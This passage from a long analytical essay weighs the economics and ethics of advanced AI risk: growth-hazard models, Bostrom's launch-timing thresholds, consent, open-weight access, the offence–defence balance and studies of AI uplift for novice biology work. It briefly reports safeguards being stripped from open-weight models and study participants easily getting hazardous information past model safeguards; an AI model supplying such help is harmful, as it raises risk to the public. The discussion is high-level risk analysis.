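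This helps only if there is safety on the other side. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will come sooner or later, and speeding up for a while doesn't change that. So the paper needs a reason to expect the hazard to fall, and the reason it offers is wealth. In its model:

yearly hazard = constant × A^α × s^β

Here A is the level of technology, and s is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption constant and spend the whole gain on safety, s halves and the hazard falls to half its old level (2 × ¼ = ½).

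Whether people give up consumption for safety depends on how much they value the extra consumption. Poor people gain a lot from a little more money, so at first the best policy is to accept the danger. Rich people gain less from it and have more to lose, so they pay for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, as pollution did in some countries that industrialised first and cleaned up later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve". If the value of extra consumption doesn't drop quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard falls too slowly for humanity to survive.

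Their simulation starts from a present hazard of 0.1% a year and growth of 2%. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never causing its own destruction. A sudden jump forward by ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years with a hazard slightly above 0.1%. This benefit is small compared with the transition risks many people expect from advanced AI.

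The result also depends on sensible policy. In a 2020 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter relayed researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treated safety policy as if all of humanity chose it together. Real companies and countries compete, and each bears only part of the danger it creates, so they will spend less on safety than everyone would like. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. In one example they give, protective measures improve over time regardless of technology, as laws and institutions might. Humanity then has a chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly, but faster growth outpaces the protection and makes a catastrophe certain. This is a serious problem for using the model to defend AI, since AI could speed up research in a few years while lawmaking and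 treaty negotiations continue at their usual pace.

The model also speeds up every technology together, but AI may advance some fields much more than others. If it improves methods for making pathogens but not vaccine production, the world moves onto a more dangerous path rather than further along the original one.

Growth has a different effect if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, doing ten in one year is as risky as doing them over ten years, so speed doesn't change the total risk. But if experiments done at the same time make each other more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the early ones, going faster raises the total risk. In both cases the safest course would be to stop, provided the world is safe with the technology it already has.

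In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) takes this to mean that humanity can escape risk by growing quickly but not by waiting. But according to a passage that 2PM quotes from the paper, the safest growth rate can be finite, in which case growing faster than that increases the risk. In the 2024 model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to regulate strictly sooner, so the argument doesn't favour leaving technology unregulated.

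Even with good policy, stagnation may be safer for a long time if today's risk is low and the most dangerous period is still ahead, as a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out. If the risk is now 0.01% a year, and advancing means fifty years at 2% a year, then advancing carries a 63% total risk. Stagnation would take 10,000 years to reach the same total.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates a chance of about 6% that faster science does harm. It multiplies a 25% chance that experts are right about how dangerous the coming period will be, a 50% chance that it isn't too late for science to affect when that period begins, and a 50% chance that faster science can't get humanity through it to safety. But all three figures are personal judgements about science in general, and AI would add dangers of its own.

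### Could obedient AI make the world more dangerous?

Nielsen thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever uses it, and that people worry too much about whether it will escape human control. An AI that obeyed every user perfectly could still raise h1, because some users want terrible things and a deep understanding of nature tends to produce dangerous knowledge as well as useful knowledge. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped make modern medicine, computers and nuclear weapons possible.

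His main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and is infectious before symptoms appear, and then to help make and release it. Nielsen considers several reasons why this might not happen:

- **The AI would refuse.** Some would, but armies and people who dislike restrictions will want systems that don't, and Esvelt's experiment shows how cheaply somebody can remove safeguards from an open-weight model. Nielsen also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build, because nature settles what is true, while people have to agree on what an AI should refuse.
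- **Such a virus may be impossible.** Nobody knows, but each of these properties exists in some virus already. Researchers once accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice.
- **Nobody wants to end the world.** The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Part of what held it back was a lack of skill, which is exactly what a superintelligence would supply.

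Nielsen thinks the best reply is that humanity will protect itself in other ways. Governments can control the machines that make DNA, companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the police will have superintelligence too. People have usually dealt with new technologies by allowing them and fixing problems as they arise. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but he doubts it will work for long, because AI may produce dangerous inventions faster than institutions can respond, and some simple weapons are very hard to defend against.

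He also thinks alignment research can make matters worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI to give the kind of answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and the money that followed helped start the race towards superintelligence. In the break-even rule, such research may lower x but also bring about a world with a higher h1 sooner. If x were zero but AI doubled the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.2%, the risk over a century would rise from 9.5% to 18%.

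*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar possibility in a growth model. If AI speeds up the economy but does nothing to reduce existential risks, the yearly risk of extinction rises as the economy grows. Greater wealth doesn't make people safer in this case, as it does in the model with good safety policy.

Nielsen's argument shows that alignment isn't enough, but not that h1 will be higher than h0. That depends partly on whether a cheap way to destroy humanity exists and, if so, whether people would have found it without AI. Nielsen says AI might quickly uncover things that would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or that nobody would ever have discovered. If people would eventually have found a way to destroy humanity anyway, AI mostly brings the danger forward, and it might be better to face that danger with AI on the defenders' side. If they never would have found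 one, AI has created a danger that humanity wouldn't otherwise have faced.

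## Safer for whom, and who may accept the risk?

So far, "safer" has mostly meant that humanity is less likely to suffer a catastrophe. It can also mean that people now alive can expect to live longer, and the two don't always go together. Suppose a company could launch a superintelligence today, with a 50% chance that it kills everyone and a 50% chance that it ends ageing and lets people live for 1,400 years on average. If it launched, someone with 40 years left could expect 700. But humanity's chance of getting through the century would fall to 50% at best, from about 93%, based on Ord's estimates of the dangers other than AI.

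If governments held superintelligence back for a hundred years, and safety researchers used the time to cut the risk from 50% to 1%, humanity would be much safer, but almost everyone alive today would die before it arrived.

### Where the 97% comes from

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everybody's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises expected lifespan when:

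(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The threshold is this high because the prize is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

The result also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. At Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life about 23 years from now is worth half as much as one today, and most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. On the other hand, life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer.

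People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them on the spot, although it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom models this with a figure from health economics, on which a life twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much. Applying his values to the choice between launching now and never launching gives these thresholds:

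| How people value their years | Launching now is better below a risk of |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Distant years count less (3% a year) | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good after the launch | 72% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% |

### How long should people now alive want to wait?

If safety research is reducing the risk, people can also launch later. The rule is like the one for humanity's survival, except that the danger of waiting is now each person's own death. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to:

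x = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m1 is the rate after it (0.07%), and r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times, without discounting or risk aversion:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Threshold | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
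|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when research is neither very slow nor very fast, and mostly when the risk starts high. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small.

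Discounting can change when it is best to launch. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the table, but with a 3% discount rate it is best to wait 29 years. If life would be twice as good after the launch, launching at once is best again. This effect is limited, because a better future is also a reason to make sure of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%. Risk aversion lengthens the waits, though not dramatically at the level Bostrom uses.

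### Why he favours a short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the real system instead of weaker ones and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

Suppose research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year during this early period. By the formula above, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above about 2%. Once progress slows to 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32%. The best pause therefore tends to last months or a few years. It can even make sense, as in Bostrom's motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", to hurry through the years before the system exists so that this period of fast progress starts sooner.

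He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly during the pause. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails one test in five, so a single pass is weak evidence that it is safe. A run of passes justifies an earlier launch, and repeated failures justify a longer wait. The tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

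Someone must also be able to pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer that uses its lead for safety work until a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but this would increase the risk that work moves into military programmes or that the pause becomes permanent. His plan is hard to combine with widely distributed control, because a developer that pauses can't stop others with equally capable systems from launching them.

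### What the models leave out

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. His models give humanity's survival no value of its own, so human extinction is no worse in them than a disaster that kills everyone now alive but leaves others to carry on.

Even modest concern for future generations would delay the best launch considerably. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch for people now alive comes after about nine years, when the risk is 19%, and gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. Waiting another ten years would reduce their life expectancy by a tenth, to about 820 years, but would lower the risk to 6%. Someone who would give up 10% of their own expected years for all future generations should prefer the later launch.

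Longer lives might also come without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. He includes this as a variation but doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, and his 97% figure depends on superintelligence being the only way to get the extra years.

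In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper reduces people's interests to their own well-being. Like many others, he cares about future generations, and a calculation that ignores this preference doesn't measure what is good for him by his own standards. Bostrom does consider love for family members, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument works only for relatives who are already alive.

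Another critic asks what the 97% threshold would mean if the deaths were certain. Suppose someone offered to give a random 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Each person would face the same odds as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, so the simple model rates the two equally. Most people would find the offer horrifying, yet anyone who cares about future generations should think the launch is worse, because the offer leaves survivors who can have children.

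Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only whether a launch raises life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable, which is why he added other considerations. He also thought that killing people at random might differ morally from letting technology progress, and pointed out that the offer would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

His reply deals with the 97%, but it works less well for the timing models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk reaches 32%. The critic can repeat the offer with 32% of humanity as the victims, and it is still horrifying. Bostrom can still say, as the paper does, that his models cover only part of what matters and don't settle policy, but then nobody should quote their launch dates as advice.

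### How much is extra wealth worth?

People expect AI to bring faster economic growth as well as longer life. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk would be worth taking for that growth. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

He describes this with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they already are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit. If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

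In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones puts the value at six years' consumption for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and whose willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer if they survived a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the average American shouldn't use AI at all.

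His second model has a single risk at the start, followed by growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Because of the ceiling, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7% when γ is 2. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, so medical progress matters far more than wealth. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that a large gain in lifespan could justify a large risk to the people who would live longer. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods should accept a much smaller risk.

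Jones also tries giving more weight to the future. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since there is so much to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations live longer too. This result assumes that humanity could not get the same medicine later. If safer AI or ordinary research could provide it in fifty years, taking the risk now would only bring it fifty years sooner, and distant generations would have little reason to want that risk taken.

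In these calculations, the danger from AI ends after society has made its choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a less favourable growth scenario, in which the yearly extinction risk rises as the economy grows. A 0.5% chance of dying with everyone else shortens a person's life expectancy as much as a 0.5% chance of dying alone. If AI medicine lowered the yearly death rate by half a percentage point while AI-driven growth raised the yearly extinction risk by the same amount, nobody's life expectancy would rise, and humanity would be in much greater danger.

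### Whose survival sets the threshold?

The decision to launch may belong to a government or company that cares more about its own survival than about humanity's. The threatened government in the previous section would therefore launch at a higher risk than humanity should accept, and individuals can have even higher thresholds. These figures assume that safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year:

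| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when the risk falls to about |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% |
| A threatened government | 1% | 9% |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 19% |
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 48% |

When the risk is between 1% and 9%, the government wants to launch, but humanity should want it to wait. A safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 5% can therefore tempt the government to launch too early.

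Whether the technique does harm depends on what would have happened without it. At the old rate of progress, the risk would have reached 9% after about three years, and the government would have launched then. A launch at 5% is safer. But the technique does harm if, during those three years, other countries would have persuaded the government to wait, or a more careful developer would have removed the threat. So safety researchers have more reason to worry about publishing a technique when an agreement to wait is achievable.

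The launch date also depends on how many people have control. If ten governments could each launch a superintelligence, the date would depend on whichever felt most threatened, even if the other nine were willing to wait for the risk to fall to 1%. With a single controller, it would depend on that controller's fears and ambitions. A chief executive, for example, might want to launch early for profit or glory, or because of a serious illness.

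### The old, the young, the sick and the poor

The table also shows why people can disagree about timing even if they agree about the risk. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer AI, but someone with terminal cancer may not live that long. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date is generally earlier for people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy than for people who are comfortable and secure.

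Poverty increases what people could gain from AI as well as reducing what they have to lose. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption. If the yearly extinction risk is 2%, the average American should not use AI at all, while the poorer person would gain by using it until their consumption had risen by about 70%.

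Many people think governments should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The argument is weaker if extra years matter less once someone has had a full life. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, because they might never reach 70. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people seem to value more life. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

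All this describes people's interests, which may differ from what they would choose. A dying grandmother may prefer to delay advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake. Häggström suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life. That is only a guess, but it is a reason to ask people what they would choose.

### Does humanity have to agree?

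*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Superintelligence offers far more than five minutes, so the right answer might be different, but the taxi driver at least asked the passenger. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also raises the question of consent, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is a good idea.

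Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

One reply is that waiting also affects people who never agreed to it. Some of those who die during the wait would have accepted the gamble. A majority with decades left to live could vote to wait, and a dying minority would lose their chance of being saved. Häggström's side can answer that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an existing one. This moral view is common, but it supports an enforced ban less well, because a ban stops people who want to attempt the rescue.

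Informed consent would also be hard to obtain. Estimates of the risk differ so widely that nobody could tell voters how much risk they were accepting. Children and future generations couldn't vote, although they would have the most years at stake. A vote could still show whether people want anyone to take the risk on their behalf, and a company that launches without one makes that decision for them.

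People might also answer differently depending on who would control the AI. Suppose a launch succeeds but the AI's owners give the new medicine to only one person in ten, while everyone else still has 40 years to live. Average life expectancy would rise at any launch risk below 77%, but nine in ten people would have accepted a chance of death and received nothing for it.

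## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

One way to prevent the owners of an AI from keeping its benefits for themselves is to give everybody the AI. OpenAI's founders proposed something close to this in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.

### The argument at OpenAI's founding

The journalist Steven Levy asked two of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether sharing AI freely would also help "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together they can contain the rest, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI far stronger than everything else, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

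Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI risk, replied within a week. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start. If he publishes his work, he loses that head start, and the most careless person in the world then determines how fast AI is developed.

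Alexander accepted that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because the main worry is then who owns it. But he doubted that a monopoly would be as bad as the founders feared. He argued that if a company became a quarter as powerful as the government, the government would notice and act. Only an AI that improved extremely fast could overpower the government before it reacted, and in that case sharing the research with malicious people would be foolish.

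Bostrom's view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is more mixed. He agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group takes control of the future. But it also makes the race closer, so a leading developer that needed six more months for safety work might lose its lead to someone less careful. He adds that attack may be much easier than defence with some technologies, in which case disaster becomes more likely as more independent actors get them. He also doubts that many AI systems would reliably restrain one another. But he thinks outsiders could improve safety, because developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its performance. He therefore favours openness about safety methods and goals more than about code.

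OpenAI's leaders soon had similar doubts. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, then the laboratory's research director, accepted that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. Sutskever wrote that as AI came closer, it would make sense to be less open, and "totally OK to not share the science", as long as everyone benefited from the result.

Alexander has also changed his mind, in the other direction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explains that he and other critics had assumed AI would consist of clever algorithms that anyone could copy and improve. Instead, it needed enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one. He is now neutral about open-weight models. His argument about the race is therefore weaker than it was in 2015, but the worry about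 misuse remains, because someone who wants to make a weapon may not need a better model.

### Zuckerberg and Buterin

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known later case for open models in an open letter in July 2024. He argued that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults, which reduces accidental harm. He expected governments and large companies to keep small attackers from doing deliberate harm, because these institutions can run the same models on far more computers. He thought hostile states would steal closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mostly put everyone else at a disadvantage.

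Bostrom's paper partly supports the point about computing power. He writes that if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining advantage goes largely to whoever has the most computers, who tend to be people and states that are already rich and powerful. That may be good for public order, but it would empower individuals less than Altman hopes. Zuckerberg's argument also assumes that extra computing power provides extra protection. A government with a million times as many chips as a terrorist can search its own software for flaws much more thoroughly, but it can't make a vaccine factory run a million times faster. In 2025 Zuckerberg himself wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released.

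Others put more weight on the dangers of closed AI. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks that a few proprietary systems controlling what everybody reads would do considerably more harm than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open models. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, so the best researchers should be able to study leading AI without joining one of a few secretive companies. This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but it doesn't show that everybody needs a copy of the weights.

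Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear of concentrated power but doesn't expect wide access alone to protect people. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking whether a claim is true. He calls this programme "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive or decentralised. He points out that free societies have often done well in places that are easy to defend, such as the mountains of Switzerland, where people didn't need a powerful ruler to protect them.

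The same model can help design a vaccine or a virus, so Buterin's proposal is best understood as a conditional claim that wide access is safe if people build the defences in time. Air filters in every school would help no matter who controls AI, but they would matter more if millions of people had a capable biology assistant.

### Many people with a small chance each

Altman was right that most people are good, but one malicious person is enough to cause some kinds of harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who fears that powerful AI will give malicious but otherwise average people abilities they now lack. If enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, he expects that one will eventually use it.

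Suppose ten million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is then:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.01, or about 1%

Over a century, the chance of at least one incident is about 63%, even though any given year has a 99% chance of passing without one. The figures are invented, but splitting the one-in-a-billion chance into two parts is useful because different measures affect different parts of the calculation. Suppose one person in a million tries each year, which makes ten attempts, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

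| What changes | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| Police stop half the plots early | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Suppliers' screening blocks nine attempts in ten | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Both | 5 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| AI makes success ten times as likely, with no new defences | 10 | 1% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
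| AI does this, and both defences are in place | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |

Early detection of an outbreak can reduce a third factor, the number of people who die. If health officials notice a new disease in wastewater and isolate the first patients, a successful release may never become a catastrophe.

The table assumes that the defences fail independently. But if nine in ten DNA suppliers check their orders, a competent attacker will go to the tenth, so the screening will block far fewer than nine in ten attempts. The table also treats the ten million as if they were alike. The figure would still be 1% if ten of them tried every year and the others never would. Giving AI to those others adds no attackers, and some of them will use it to build defences. But nobody can identify the ten in advance, and the publisher of an open-weight model cannot refuse them.

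Physical obstacles can keep an attack's chance of success low even when information is freely available. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera lists the steps of making and using a biological weapon, such as obtaining materials, assembling DNA, growing the organism, keeping it stable, and testing and spreading it. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is less than 1%. She concludes that AI help with a few steps would leave the overall chance extremely low.

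If an attack requires seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, any one attempt has a 0.8% chance of succeeding. If AI made one step certain, that chance would only double, to 1.6%. But if AI raised the odds of every step to 75%, it would rise to about 13%, 17 times the original chance. So the danger depends a great deal on whether AI can help with the manual steps as well as the planning.

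### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some weapons might have no such obstacles. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is "easy nukes". Building a real nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. But physicists in the 1930s couldn't have known this beforehand. Suppose instead that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly ban such common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, cities would soon become too dangerous to live in.

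The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, no authority can reliably settle conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want destruction.

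Protecting against easy nukes would require stronger policing. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings for anything suspicious and alerts a human officer, who can send help or the police. He does not recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it, but he claims that little else might work if somebody discovered easy nukes.

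One objection is that nobody has shown that the urn contains a black ball. Humanity has made a huge number of inventions without drawing one, but that is weak evidence about technologies unlike the earlier ones, and engineered pathogens are the obvious candidate. Another objection is that most dangerous technologies require materials or equipment that are easier to monitor than people. Governments guard uranium without monitoring most people, and they could guard DNA synthesis machines in the same way. Bostrom's "easy nukes" example is frightening because he assumes the weapons require nothing that governments could guard like this.

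The surveillance also brings a new danger. If it eliminated a 1% yearly risk but gave its operators a 0.2% chance each year of establishing a permanent tyranny, the total risk over a century would fall from 63% to 18%, which is much better but still far from safe. If the original risk were only 0.1% a year, the surveillance would increase the total risk.

People who favour open models because they value freedom can have both if Bostrom's hypothesis is false. But if it is true, and anyone can run a dangerous model at home, governments may end up watching what people do there. Restricting a few models might then take away less freedom than restricting everybody who could use them.

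### What tips the balance

The offence–defence balance depends partly on cost. Defenders are at a disadvantage if an attack costs thousands and protection costs billions. Speed also matters. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but many computers still hadn't installed it two months later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt hospitals across Britain. How often each side has to succeed matters too. Someone releasing a pandemic virus may need to succeed only once, while a hacker trying to steal data from deep inside a bank may have to get past several defences without setting off an alarm.

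The balance can also reverse as both sides put in more effort, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). If two tiny armies face each other across a long border, the attackers can walk through a gap. If both armies keep doubling in size, the defenders eventually cover the whole border, and further growth helps them more than the attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the search for software flaws can follow the same pattern.

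Suppose a program has ten flaws, both sides search with equal skill, and the defenders fix every flaw they find before the attackers can use it. The attackers get in if they find any flaw the defenders missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

As tools for finding software flaws improve, they first help attackers, who can use them to find flaws that defenders haven't noticed. Past the middle of the range of tool quality, further improvement helps defenders because hardly any flaws are left. Widely available AI might push software through this whole range in a few years. In the break-even rule, the dangerous middle period would add to the transition risk, and the safer period afterward would lower h1.

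This good outcome depends on defenders repairing flaws quickly. If they fix only four in five of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the attackers' chance in the last row is 90% instead of 9.5%. The flaws must also be fixable. Defenders can't quickly patch the human immune system, and a vaccine protects only against the diseases it was made for, so biology may not pass the turning point unless people build defences against many pathogens at once, such as clean indoor air.

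### Evidence from biology

By early 2025, language models were outscoring experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on test questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialities (METR, 2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that helped make the test, also gave parts of it to three dozen leading experts. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the experts averaged 22%, novices helped by language models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

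The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based tasks. People with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm, despite the models' safeguards. The study was fairly small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 others doing the programming ones. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

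None of these people had to do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial is evidence about models without safeguards.

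| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance, and the difference on cell culture narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Participants with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement.

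So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models on people like the participants, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the group with models to finish, and 12% of the other group. So few finished that, if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The participants were also given a laboratory and supplies, which a terrorist would have to arrange, and they never had to combine the steps into one project.

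Hong and colleagues suggest that models that beat virologists on a test helped so little in the laboratory because novices can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to learn by watching somebody. The models were also at fault, because they often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a November 2026 digest by Homeland Security News Wire.

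This affects how long the result will hold. Lack of manual skill will remain an obstacle at least until machines do the laboratory work, but newer models tend to give wrong advice less often, and the models in the trial are more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this size with 2026 models.

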